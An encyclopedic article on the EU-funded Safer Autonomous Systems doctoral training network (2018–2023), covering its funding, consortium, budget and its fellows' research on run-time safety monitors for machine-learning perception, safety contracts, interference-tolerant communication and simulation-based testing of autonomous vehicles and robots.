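# Safer Autonomous Systems (ETN-SAS), an EU doctoral training network, 2018–2023

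## How the network was set up, paid for and staffed

Safer Autonomous Systems (SAS, or ETN-SAS) was a doctoral training network in safety engineering that ran from November 2018 to April 2023. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, coordinated the network. The EU funded it with up to €4,114,731 from Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, under grant 812788. Seven organisations in five countries employed the researchers, who worked on cars, ships, robots and other machines that act without a human operator. The network had 15 positions for doctoral researchers, numbered ESR1 to ESR15 in its documents, where ESR stands for "early-stage researcher". These researchers are also commonly called fellows in EU usage.

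### European Training Networks and the 2018 call

SAS was funded by the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the part of EU research funding that pays for the training and mobility of researchers. Under Horizon 2020, their main scheme for doctoral candidates was the Innovative Training Network, in which universities, institutes and companies from several countries recruited and trained a group of researchers together. SAS was a European Training Network, the general variant, which received most of the scheme's money. Of the other two variants, European Industrial Doctorates required long stays in industry and European Joint Doctorates required joint or multiple degrees.

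The European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2018) distinguished beneficiaries from partner organisations. Beneficiaries signed the grant agreement, received EU money and employed the fellows. Partner organisations contributed in ways such as hosting visits, but did not sign the agreement and could not employ fellows. Fellows could have any nationality. They had to be in the first four years of their research careers and without a doctorate, and they could not have spent more than 12 of the previous 36 months in the country where they were being hired. The EU would pay for at most 36 months per fellow, and a network could last at most 48 months, including recruitment.

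The European Commission's *Guide for Applicants* (2018), which covers the following year's call, also limits this type of network to 540 person-months, a person-month being one month of one fellow's employment. Fifteen fellows at 36 months each make exactly 540, so SAS was as large as it could be. The same guide makes enrolment in a doctoral programme optional, but SAS planned for all 15 of its fellows to work towards a PhD.

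Applications closed on 17 January 2018. The Research Executive Agency, the EU body that ran the call, received 1,419 proposals for European Training Networks, and 1,265 of them scored above the quality threshold of 70%, according to its *Flash information on the overall results of a call for proposals*. Those proposals requested €4.65 billion in total, but the agency had only €375 million to award, so funding depended on ranking near the top. Scientific and training quality counted for half of the marks, impact for 30% and implementation for 20%. Across all three variants of the training network scheme, the EU signed 157 grants from 1,650 evaluated proposals, a success rate of 9.5%, according to *ITN under Horizon 2020*.

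### The organisations

Davy Pissoort, a professor at KU Leuven's Bruges Campus and head of its Mechatronics Group, coordinated the network. The beneficiaries were KU Leuven, the University of York, the French national research centre CNRS (through its LAAS laboratory in Toulouse), the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer and three companies: Robert Bosch, the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and the Dutch ship-systems supplier RH Marine.

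The ten partner organisations were Airbus Operations, the tractor maker CNH Industrial Belgium, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, Jaguar Land Rover, the ship-certification company Lloyd's Register, the farm-robot maker Naïo Technologies, Portable Medical Technology of Ireland, the German sensor maker Sick, the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern. All 17 names appear in *Safer Autonomous Systems*, a page on the private website Opendata, web and dolomites, which copies open data from CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

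When the network was set up, York and Lloyd's Register already led the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which works on standards and training for the safety of robots and autonomous systems. *Safer Autonomous Systems Training Network* (Pissoort, 2021) lists that link among the consortium's advantages.

### The problem and the research plan

Pissoort traces the problem to two assumptions behind existing safety standards: that a human can take over at any moment, and that a system stops changing once it is in use. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars, relies on a driver who is present and in control, according to *SaFeR*, a researchportal.be register entry for a similarly named training network.

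An autonomous system cannot rely on a human to take over quickly, because a passenger who has not been paying attention may need minutes to take control. Cutting the power is a sensible emergency response for many machines, but it is dangerous for a car on a busy highway. An autonomous system therefore has to be "fail-operational", which means that it must keep working after a fault, perhaps with fewer functions, monitor its own safety and choose a safe reaction. Machine learning also undermines the assumption that the system stays the same, because a system that goes on learning may behave differently from the one that the assessors approved. According to SAS 2021's *Program* (2021), Peter Munk of Bosch told a SAS workshop that carmakers do most of their safety work before production starts and little to improve a car's safety concept afterwards.

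Physical testing alone was not enough to validate autonomous driving. Pissoort quotes Michael Bolle, then head of corporate research at Bosch, who estimated that it would take 100,000 years. Pissoort doesn't show how this number was derived, so it is better read as an order of magnitude, but it does explain why the network relied so heavily on simulation.

On its *Project* page, ETN-SAS went further than this reasoning allows, claiming that existing self-driving cars, if deployed immediately, would have far fewer accidents than human drivers. It offered no evidence, and the rest of the page explains why nobody yet had an accepted way to demonstrate such a claim. The network's stated main objective was public trust, but none of the 15 projects that Pissoort describes was designed to measure it. The working assumption was that demonstrably safer systems would earn that trust.

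Engineers build a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They begin with an overall claim, for instance that a ship can sail a certain route without an unacceptable risk of collision. They break this into smaller claims about sensors, software and operating conditions, and support each one with test results or analysis. The claim is limited to "acceptably" safe because no finite body of evidence can rule out every accident. ETN-SAS at first wrote of proving that behaviour "remains safe under all possible conditions". By 2021 Pissoort had changed the wording to "acceptably safe", but still wrote of proving this under "all possible conditions".

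For a conventional machine, engineers complete the safety case before it enters service. Pissoort expected that some autonomous systems would have to complete part of the safety case while running. A car that depends on data from other vehicles cannot be tested with every combination of vehicles in advance, but it can check on the road that the data arrive intact and on time.

The network organised its research into three work packages that correspond to the parts of a safety case:

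- Work package 1, with five fellows, dealt with design: monitors that watch a system in operation, agreements between cooperating machines about what each guarantees, and software and communications that tolerate faults.
- Work package 2, with four fellows, dealt with evidence, mostly from simulation and mathematical models. It included hazards that arise when a component works as built but not well enough. Pissoort's example is a camera that detects people correctly in only 99.9% of cases.
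- Work package 3, with six fellows, dealt with assurance, meaning the argument that joins design and evidence. One of its projects concerned legal liability.

Three more work packages covered training, communication and management.

ETN-SAS planned to keep its research practical by using seven case studies from industry. Three came from transport (a self-driving vehicle, a pilotless plane and an autonomous ship), two from farming (a driverless tractor and a field robot), one from medicine (a conversational bot for clinics) and one from the oil industry (an autonomous drilling platform). These match the partner companies' businesses closely enough to suggest that the companies supplied the problems. The range was broad for 15 people. The summary of results in CORDIS's *Safer Autonomous Systems*, the network's final report, mentions work on cars, a ship and clinical bots, and the list of deliverables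 adds drilling. Neither mentions a tractor or a pilotless plane.

### Supervision, secondments and events

Each fellow was to have two academic supervisors and one from outside academia, spread over at least two countries. ETN-SAS set aside the first six months for recruitment and planned to begin research and training in month seven, May 2019. A fellow who started then on a 36-month contract would finish in April 2022, six months before the network was due to end. Anyone hired after the first twelve months could not complete 36 months within the original term.

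Fellows were also to spend time at other organisations in the network. EU rules allowed these stays, called secondments, to take up to 30% of a fellowship, or nearly 11 months out of 36. The employer kept paying the fellow and, for stays of six months or less, had to cover travel and accommodation from its institutional money. Tianlei Miao, the fellow working on autonomous ships, spent several months with the Performance at Sea group at MARIN, ETN SAS's *News* reported.

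The list of deliverables on CORDIS gives the plan for joint events. The organisations would hold a kick-off meeting in Bruges to settle the secondments and begin recruitment. The fellows would then gather five times, in York, Toulouse, Munich, Wageningen and Nuneaton, before a final conference in Leuven. The network also planned sessions at outside conferences, including a 2019 workshop at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and a 2020 special session at DSN, a conference on dependable systems.

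These entries are plans, and the pandemic changed at least some of them. The fourth gathering was planned for MARIN's premises in Wageningen, but RH Marine organised it on Microsoft Teams from 3 to 7 May 2021. Jens Vankeirsbilck, who wrote many of the network's news posts, announced its first online problem-solving session for 6 May. SAS held a workshop at DSN on 21 June 2021, a year later than planned, which Waeselynck, Ferreira and Sartori (2021) documented in *Workshop on Safer Autonomous Systems*. The programme included speakers from Bosch, Sick and Airbus and six of the fellows. The list of deliverables does not establish that the other gatherings took place where planned.

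### The six-month extension

SAS was due to end on 31 October 2022, the date that Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Safer Autonomous Systems* entry still gives, but its last reporting period ran to 30 April 2023. The network lasted 54 months, six more than the normal maximum, and its final report contains no explanation for the extra months.

The most likely reason for the extension is COVID-19, though this is an inference. In *COVID-19 Flexibility*, Michaela Bitsakis (2020) explained on behalf of the Research Executive Agency that networks could ask for up to six extra months because of the pandemic. SAS's extension was exactly six months, the ordinary rules did not allow projects to run past 48 months, and the network had had to move events online. Three of the 15 positions also changed hands during the project, so extra time would have been welcome whatever the formal reason.

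The maximum grant stayed fixed despite the extra time, so employers had to cover additional costs themselves or find the money within the grant. Bitsakis (2020), in *COVID-19 in the MSCA*, specified that employers could lengthen fellows' contracts with unspent institutional money but not with unspent family allowances.

### The budget

The EU paid fixed amounts for each person-month, so the whole budget can be reconstructed from the European Commission's rates for the 2018 call. A fellow's living allowance was €3,270 a month before tax and social contributions, multiplied by a coefficient for the country of employment. The EU added a mobility allowance of €600 a month and, for fellows with a spouse, registered partner or dependent children, a family allowance of €500. The employing organisation received €1,800 per person-month for research, training and networking, and €1,200 for management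 and overheads.

Nobody could know in advance which fellows would have families, so the agency used an average. *ITN* (2015), an online note for applicants, explains that the application form assumed that half of the fellows would qualify, which gives €250 per person-month. A beneficiary's share is then:

person-months × (3,270 × country coefficient + 600 + 250 + 1,800 + 1,200)

KU Leuven had 144 person-months and a Belgian coefficient of 100%, which gives a monthly rate of €7,120 and a total of €1,025,280. York also had 144 person-months, but the British coefficient of 139.8% raises the rate to €8,421.46 and the total to €1,212,690. Both totals match the amounts in the open-data copy, as do the other five.

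| Beneficiary | Country coefficient | Person-months (inferred) | Fellows (inferred) | Maximum EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | 100.0% | 144 | 4 | €1,025,280 |
| University of York | 139.8% | 144 | 4 | €1,212,690 |
| CNRS | 115.7% | 72 | 2 | €549,604 |
| Fraunhofer | 97.0% | 72 | 2 | €505,576 |
| HORIBA MIRA | 139.8% | 36 | 1 | €303,172 |
| RH Marine | 107.9% | 36 | 1 | €265,619 |
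| Robert Bosch | 97.0% | 36 | 1 | €252,788 |

The allocation of fellows and the €250 are strong inferences from the amounts. Seven separate figures match to within a euro, the months add up to 540, and the 2021 workshop programme lists two fellows each at CNRS and Fraunhofer. The match also makes a copying error in the amounts unlikely.

York stood to receive €187,410 more than KU Leuven, the coordinator, for the same number of fellows. The whole difference was in the living allowance, which paid for salaries. Each university had €432,000 for research, training and overheads. KU Leuven got no separate payment for coordinating. The rules let beneficiaries redistribute institutional money among themselves by private agreement, but the published shares would not show whether they did. The high British coefficient also brought the proposal close to the rule that no country could take more than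 40% of a grant. York and HORIBA MIRA together accounted for 36.8%, and moving one more position from Belgium to Britain would have raised that to about 44% and made the proposal ineligible.

All these amounts are maximums, and actual spending was probably lower. According to *ITN*, the European Commission estimated that only about 15% of fellows in such networks qualified for the family allowance. At that rate, SAS would have left about €94,500 unclaimed even if it had used every person-month, and any month in which a position was vacant would have reduced spending further.

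The maximum grant comes to about €274,300 per fellow. The average network under Horizon 2020 received €3.35 million for 12.2 fellows, or about €274,600 each. SAS was larger than most networks but no more expensive per fellow. This is little indication of how well it was run, because monthly rates are fixed and the cost of a fellow depends almost entirely on the country of employment and the length of the contract.

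## Designing systems that stay safe while they run

A self-driving car cannot safely cut its power on a busy highway, so engineers usually give it a run-time monitor, a component that intervenes when it detects danger.

Engineers know how to build such monitors for simple machines. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe a factory robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. Distance alone is not enough for a car in traffic, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for another vehicle, and would be of little use if it stopped for every object. Telling pedestrians from vehicles in camera images requires a machine-learning model. Nobody can write a complete specification for such a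 model, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence, so the monitor has to check the model as well as the car.

Raul Sena Ferreira, the fellow in position ESR1, worked on this problem at LAAS-CNRS with Joris Guérin, Jérémie Guiochet, Hélène Waeselynck and others.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Much of the earlier research aimed to detect out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Researchers expected a model to do well on familiar inputs and badly on the rest. Unfamiliar inputs include a picture of a frog given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, an ordinary scene degraded by fog or a failing camera, and an image altered by an attacker to fool the model.

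*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets covering five kinds of out-of-distribution data: new classes, noise, anomalies, shifts in conditions and adversarial attacks. The monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. Three monitors are too few to judge the whole field, but several of the methods had performed well in their original papers, which raised questions about how researchers had measured success.

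Another fellow, Dejana Ugrenovic, worked on the same kind of detection at KU Leuven. Her 2020 paper, listed in ETN SAS's *Conference papers*, compares single anomaly detectors with ensembles.

### Measuring safety gained and availability lost

A useful evaluation of a safety monitor has to measure how much the monitor hinders the system's job as well as the accidents it prevents, since a monitor could prevent every accident by never letting a car move. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for this, based on two scores for what happens after each prediction: a safety score, which falls when the system does something hazardous, and a mission score, which falls when it fails to do its job.

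- Safety Gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual Hazard is the average safety score that a perfect model would earn minus the average with the monitor.
- Availability Cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In principle, each score sums over everything that happens until the end of the drive or flight. Engineers can't compute that for every possible situation, so they estimate the scores on a labelled set of test cases. The accuracy of the estimates is limited by how closely those cases match real operation.

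For an image classifier, the simplest rule sets the safety score to 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 when the monitor rejects a correct answer and 1 otherwise. The three measures are then the shares of all images on which the monitor catches an error, misses an error, or rejects a correct answer.

For example, suppose engineers test a classifier on 1,000 images, 150 of which are out-of-distribution, and add a detector that rejects exactly those 150.

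| | Out-of-distribution (rejected) | Familiar (accepted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Classifier right | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 80 errors, so its Safety Gain is 0.08. It misses 20, for a Residual Hazard of 0.02, and discards 70 correct answers, for an Availability Cost of 0.07. A perfect detector of errors would score 0.10, 0 and 0. Yet many researchers scored monitors only on whether they flagged the out-of-distribution images, regardless of whether the classifier was right about them, and the detector in this example would get a perfect score by that method.

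The simple rule also has a weakness, because it treats all errors as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues point out that it is much less dangerous for a car to mistake a 30 limit for a 20 limit than to mistake a stop sign for a 30 limit.

They tried the measures on three tasks. In the simplest, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the brightness of the test images. One monitor used the classifier's internal features, and another used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The classifier-based monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154, which works out to catching 23% of the errors and rejecting 23% of the correct answers, no better than random alarms. The auto-encoder monitor caught 57% of the errors but rejected 45%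 of the correct answers. They deliberately kept both monitors simple because the aim was to demonstrate the measures, but the result is consistent with the 2021 benchmark.

The other two tasks tested the monitor as part of a whole system. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency brake. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels. The monitor stopped the car when contrast fell too low or detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The third task used 420 aerial images (70 originals and five degraded copies of each), in which a drone had to pick an emergency landing zone away from roads and buildings.

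| Task | What the evaluation counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Errors of the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian | Collisions and time spent stopped | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | not applicable |
| Drone landing | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not applicable |

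The pedestrian monitor looks excellent when judged by detector errors, but it prevented only half of the collisions and cut driving time by 80%. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, because a simulated run ended as soon as the car braked and every remaining frame counted as lost. The number of collisions was also small, about eight in 53 runs (15%), of which the monitor prevented four. For the drone, the two kinds of measure differ for another reason. A count of unsafe candidates does not include false alarms, but rejecting a good landing zone can itself be dangerous if no other safe zone is available.

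### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliarity

A monitor's score depends heavily on what the evaluator counts, so someone has to decide what the monitor is for. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2023, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that a monitor should detect the model's errors. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argued that the monitor should reject everything outside that scope. They considered out-of-distribution detection only a proxy for this task and gave several reasons to think it a poor one.

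One problem with using out-of-distribution detection as a stand-in for error detection is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. As CIFAR-10 images were brightened in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. Any point at which the images become "out-of-distribution" is a matter of choice. Even with an agreed boundary, the two tasks would differ, because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. A monitor that rejected only unfamiliar inputs would therefore discard some correct answers and let some errors through. The definition of "out-of-distribution" also ignores the model, although two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes and so need different monitors. Finally, there is little need for a stand-in during evaluation, because researchers have labelled test images and can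 check which predictions are wrong.

To test how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine out-of-distribution sets and used two network designs, giving 54 test scenarios. They then used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the median share of errors that the detector caught was below 93%. It raised no false alarms in these cases, because a model cannot correctly classify an image from a class it was not trained on. The detector did worse on degraded images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

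The 7% cannot be assumed to hold for a real vehicle, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the researchers put into the test. The rarer such images are in operation, the larger the share of errors that come from familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution detector could therefore miss most of the errors of a car that drives almost entirely in ordinary conditions.

The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. One method, Outside-the-Box, records the range of a network's internal activations during training and rejects inputs whose activations fall outside it. It was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors caught, but not when they counted unfamiliar images caught. They improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified, since these stretch the "normal" range. The average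 share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while precision, the share of alarms that were justified, stayed almost unchanged at 68%. The gain is small but statistically significant across the 54 scenarios.

### SENA and SiMOOD

Ferreira's next monitor put the argument into practice. In 2023 Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA*, described a monitor that learns from the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. For each class, it works as follows:

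1. It passes the training images of that class through the network and records the activations of the penultimate layer, keeping correct and incorrect classifications apart.
2. It estimates how densely the correct activations cluster and keeps only the most typical ones, at a setting of 10%. This saves memory and removes outliers.
3. It measures the distances among these typical examples, and the distances between them and the misclassified ones.
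4. It finds the region where the two sets of distances overlap and sets a threshold at the mean of that region plus one standard deviation.

In operation, SENA computes the average distance between the new activations and the typical examples of the class the network predicts, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds the threshold. Nobody has to choose the threshold by hand or supply out-of-distribution examples.

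The researchers ran 38 experiments on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST), comparing SENA with Outside-the-Box and three monitors that use only the network's output scores. They counted a monitor as right when it rejected a wrong prediction or accepted a correct one. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for a random one. Counting the best result in each experiment gives the following:

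| Type of unfamiliar data | Experiments | SENA best | Outside-the-Box best | Another monitor best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Changed conditions | 16 | 4 | 9 (one tie) | 3 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

SENA stood out most against one adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.68 and no other monitor exceeded 0.21. It did poorly on SVHN images with altered contrast, opacity or rotation, scoring 0.27 to 0.29 while Outside-the-Box scored 0.45 to 0.55. Both methods raised many false alarms under changed conditions.

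SENA was therefore a competitive monitor but not a clear advance on Outside-the-Box, which dates from 2020. Both also outperformed the output-based monitors partly because of the test rules. Output-based monitors need a threshold, and the researchers set it using only training data, on which a good network makes few mistakes to learn from. This put those monitors at a disadvantage, but the restriction was realistic because engineers do not know in advance what a deployed system will encounter.

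The group also built SiMOOD (2022), which tests perception systems instead of protecting them. It generates out-of-distribution images by combining simulation with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most successful test cases.

### What later work has found

All of these classifier results come from small benchmark images, so they are more useful for learning how to judge a monitor than for predicting how well one would work in a current vehicle. In the group's own survey of December 2024, Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the literature was too inconsistent, in both its evaluation methods and its results, to settle which techniques work best.

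ETN-SAS researchers identified some trade-offs. Monitors that read only a model's output scores need little computation, but they seem to perform worse when the task is to find actual errors. Running several models and comparing their answers can catch more, but may take too long for a vehicle with limited computing power. A second sensor such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can check where an object is but does little to help identify it.

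The survey also found that most studies stop at raising a warning and that researchers had neglected what should happen next. The common responses are to hand control to a human, which is hazardous when time is short, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a highway. A simpler backup controller would be better, but it is hard to design one that does not need the machine-learning perception that has just failed. As partial remedies, software can remove haze from an image, a spare sensor can take over, or a system that cannot tell whether an object is a car or a truck could label it "vehicle". A better detector alone does not solve the highway problem that the network began with.

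Later research has uncovered new weaknesses in out-of-distribution detection. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks. Most were better at detecting a subtle foreign object when it resembled what the model was trained to recognise. In a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one widely used method detected red ink marks much better than black ones. The researchers recoloured the objects in otherwise identical images to rule out a quirk of the data. Methods that use a network's internal features were affected more than those that use its outputs. SENA and Outside-the-Box also use internal features, so they may share the weakness, but neither was among the 40 methods tested.

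There is still a case for out-of-distribution detection. Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU guidance calls for machine-learning systems to handle such inputs. They accept that no absolute boundary exists, so they define "out-of-distribution" separately for each test. This is a workable answer to the criticism that the term is ambiguous, but it does not help with familiar inputs that a model gets wrong. Ferreira's group never proposed dropping unfamiliar data. Its survey recommends testing monitors against every kind that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors well in fog but badly under attack. The disagreement is mostly about how to score monitors, and the argument for counting errors is strong wherever the correct answers are known.

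### Adaptation and safety contracts

Two fellows at Fraunhofer worked on what a system should do after it detects a problem. Yuan Liao's project started from the MAPE-K loop, a standard design for software that adjusts itself. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, based on shared knowledge. If a car's camera data became corrupted, for example, the loop would detect the change, identify the affected functions, plan a switch to another data source and carry it out.

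A system that adapts does not always have to behave as if the worst were happening, but the adaptation itself may go wrong. Fraunhofer IKS's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* describes Liao's answer as a platform that identifies safety-critical software components and switches automatically to a safe configuration. The outcome seems to have been narrower than planned, as the network's final report credits Liao with an initial implementation of a monitoring framework that detects untrustworthy information and looks for reliable data to replace it.

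João-Vitor Zacchi worked on systems that must cooperate in combinations nobody can test in advance, such as cars from different makers that meet on the road. A safety contract states what each system guarantees and under what conditions. In a hypothetical example, a truck might guarantee a safe distance from the truck in front as long as the front truck reports its speed ten times a second. If the reports come less often, the condition no longer holds and the truck behind must keep a longer distance.

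Engineers had mostly used such contracts for systems that do not change. The final report credits Zacchi with extending them to adapt to the surroundings while the systems run. Fraunhofer IKS compares the result to the hand signals people use in traffic, with vehicles agreeing on limits that none may cross. In related work, Okumus, Zacchi and colleagues automatically generated run-time monitors from defined expectations and tried them in CARLA on a system that assists drivers in construction zones.

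### Keeping communication links reliable

This kind of contract fails if the messages do not arrive, so two more fellows, Aleksandr Ovechkin and Hassan Tirmizi, studied electromagnetic interference, the unwanted signals that radios, motors and other electronics produce.

Ovechkin worked on OFDM, the transmission method behind modern Wi-Fi, which divides data among many closely spaced frequencies. The receiver analyses the signal in short blocks, which spreads a disturbance at a single frequency across neighbouring frequencies, an effect known as spectral leakage. The spread has a predictable shape, so in principle a receiver can use it to identify the disturbance and subtract it. Ovechkin developed two techniques based on this effect. His group also tested Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in a reverberation chamber, a metal room that exposes equipment to interference from all directions, and studied two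 industrial wireless systems for use on an agricultural vehicle.

Tirmizi worked on redundancy. Sending a message twice offers little protection if the same disturbance damages both copies in the same way, because the receiver may then get two matching wrong messages. The copies have to differ, for instance by being sent at different times. Tirmizi's final technique applied this idea to PAM-4, which sends two bits at once by using four signal levels instead of two. The levels are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can turn one into another. He used "symbol diversity", which presumably means representing the same data by different levels in each copy. The final report presents both fellows' techniques as improvements but gives no error rates for either.

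## Testing the systems and arguing that they are safe

Bosch estimates that physical validation of autonomous driving would take 100,000 years. Pissoort wants tests of all possible combinations of conditions such as rain, people in the way, intermittent contact with a supervisor and an unbalanced wheel. Even a simulator cannot run them all, so the fellows had to find good ways to choose which combinations to test.

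### Generating virtual worlds

Luca Sartori, a fellow at LAAS-CNRS, worked on generating test worlds automatically. ETN SAS's *3 steps for simulation-based testing* (2022), a blog post by Sartori, explains the procedure using a hypothetical weeding robot:

1. Engineers write a model of the possible fields and missions, with the range of each parameter (such as the number of rows) and the constraints between them. An algorithm then picks concrete values to make a test case.
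2. A simulator loads the field, and the robot's real software steers through it. One log records what the robot perceives and another records the true state of the simulated world.
3. A program called a test oracle checks the logs against the expected behaviour. If the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong by more than, say, 10 cm, the test fails and the developers look for the cause.

Some set-ups feed the failures back into the first step, so that the next round of tests can expose more of them.

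For the first step, Sartori's group used its Testing Automation Framework (TAF), which combines random sampling with constraint solving because random values alone could produce a field whose crop rows cross each other. *Integration of Test Generation Into Simulation-Based Platforms* (2022), by Sartori, Guiochet and colleagues, describes using TAF on two industrial products, a farm robot from Naïo and a Sick system that monitors a road crossing and sends tracking data to connected vehicles. The paper covers the practical work of designing the models and automating the running, logging and analysis of tests.

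### Testing every pair

Even a small model produces many combinations. Suppose a weeding robot's field has four conditions with three possible values each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Weather | Crop | Soil | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Leek | Flat | Morning |
| 2 | Dry | Carrot | Sloping | Noon |
| 3 | Dry | Lettuce | Rutted | Dusk |
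| 4 | Rain | Leek | Sloping | Dusk |
| 5 | Rain | Carrot | Rutted | Morning |
| 6 | Rain | Lettuce | Flat | Noon |
| 7 | Fog | Leek | Rutted | Noon |
| 8 | Fog | Carrot | Flat | Dusk |
| 9 | Fog | Lettuce | Sloping | Morning |

The four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so the tests must cover 54 combinations. Each test covers six, and the nine tests cover all 54 exactly once. If the robot fails whenever fog coincides with rutted soil, test 7 will expose the fault. The tests may miss a failure that needs three particular values at once, because they include only a third of the possible three-value combinations.

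Pairwise testing works well if most faults depend on no more than two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 109 recalls of medical devices and found that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. Only three recalls involved failures that needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. But the programs were mostly small or medium-sized, and another 233 recalls had too little information to analyse. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Automated Combinatorial Test Methods*, warn that pairwise coverage is not sufficient for mission-critical software.

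The standard method also assumes a fixed list of conditions, but one field may have five rows and another fifty, each with its own plants. Sartori, Waeselynck and Guiochet adapted the method to such nested data in *Pairwise Testing Revisited for Structured Data With Constraints*, presented in April 2023. Their program adds the pairs not yet covered to TAF's model as extra constraints, then checks which pairs are still missing from the generated data. They demonstrated it on a farm-robot scene and on a population of taxpayers for a tax system.

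According to *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, covering all pairs of on–off settings goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means no known method stays fast for every large case. LAAS-CNRS's *Critical autonomous systems* still describes the complexity of test environments as a major obstacle. Even so, generated tests have reached industry. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing* (2025) describes a pilot in which engineers used a search-based test generator on ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and found critical weaknesses.

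### Situation coverage at a road junction

Zaid Tahir, a fellow at York, tried another way of choosing tests, based on situation coverage. This is the share of possible operating situations that a set of tests has exercised. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) used it to generate tests in the driving simulator CARLA. In each test, a self-driving car met one other car at a T-junction. The researchers listed 12 ways the two paths could cross and eight environmental conditions, such as fog density and road friction, each with six levels.

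That gives about 20 million combinations. Twenty runs took nearly half an hour, so running every combination on the same computer would take more than 50 years. The generator therefore counted how often it had used each level of each condition and each type of crossing, and made the less-used ones more likely in the next test. This spreads the tests evenly across the levels of each condition and the types of crossing, but leaves nearly all the combinations untested.

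To find out whether coverage helped, Tahir and Alexander introduced three faults into the car's software, one at a time, and compared their generator with purely random choice. They ran 100 tests with each method and counted crashes.

| Fault | Normal setting | Faulty setting | Crashes, random | Crashes, coverage-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Software demands too much confidence before it reports a car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 69 | 58 |
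| Software ignores cars away from the centre of the image | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 54 | 51 |
| Software brakes only when the other car is very close | 2.5 m | 1 m | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more crashes than coverage-based testing with every fault, although with 100 runs per method the differences could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander argued that coverage-based testing shows more reliably which types of crossing are dangerous, because it spreads the runs evenly across them. Random testing might try one type only once, and a single crash would then give that type a failure rate of 100%.

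The car was also a poor choice for testing. It had one camera and a ready-made image detector, and it crashed in 30% of runs even when no fault was added. Some of those crashes were unavoidable because the other car turned into its path.

Nawshin Proma, who took over the position from Tahir, suspected that the faults had been too easy to find. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) repeated the comparison with milder faults, such as a confidence setting of 0.80 instead of 0.95. Proma and Alexander expected coverage to do better, but random testing again matched or beat it. With the mildest braking fault, the coverage-based tests produced 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault. Since later braking should not make a car safer, the experiment was probably too noisy to detect small differences. They concluded that at least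 this implementation gave no advantage over random generation.

The better argument for coverage is that it provides evidence for a safety case. A search for the worst failures may find more faults, but Proma and Alexander point out that its results are hard to use as evidence of thorough testing. Coverage gives engineers a figure they can cite and others can check, such as the number of tests run on each type of crossing.

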